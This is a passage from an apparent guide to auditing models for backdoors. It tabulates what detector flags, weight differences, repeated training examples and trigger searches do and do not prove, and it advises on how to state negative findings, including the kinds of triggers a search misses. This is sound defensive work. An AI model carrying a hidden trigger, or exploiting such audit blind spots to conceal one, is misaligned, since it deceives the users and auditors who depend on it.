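| A detector flags the model without returning a working input | The model resembles backdoored models on this test | Whether it has a backdoor, and what would set it off |
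| Weight differences single out a token | Fine-tuning probably affected this token unusually | Whether the token sets off anything |
| The model repeats training examples that pair the candidate with the payload | The training data probably contained this trigger | Who put it there, and why |
| The training data contain such examples, and the trigger works | This is an implanted trigger | Whether the examples were malicious, and whether there are other triggers |
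| A search finds no working candidate | This search found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect | Whether the model has another kind, or one the search missed |
| A reconstructed trigger stops working after a repair | The repair blocked this pattern | Whether the implanted trigger still works |

Different kinds of evidence can together support a stronger claim. If a phrase works only on the suspect model, and the model also repeats training examples containing that phrase, the result is unlikely to be a coincidence. Two tests that rely on the same assumption add less. For example, a pixel search and a scanner built on it may both flag a clean traffic-sign classifier because two of its signs look alike.

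A comparison with the base model can't prove intent, as the "ODE" repetition in one of Jane Street's models showed. Proof would have to come from outside the model, such as records of who supplied the poisoned examples.

Khilar suggests calling a recovered token "trigger-equivalent", because training a model on one trigger probably makes similar ones work too. The term is a good default when the auditor has no evidence from the training data. The auditor can still recommend rejecting the model, wherever the token came from.

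A negative finding needs more detail than a positive one because its value depends on what the auditor tried. "We found no backdoor" could describe ten minutes of testing or a month of it. A more useful statement would be: "We searched for strings of up to five tokens that make the model comply with harmful requests, and found none that worked on more than 30% of 150 test prompts. In earlier tests, the same search found 14 of 20 planted triggers of this kind. We did not test for triggers that depend on a topic or on earlier turns of a conversation."
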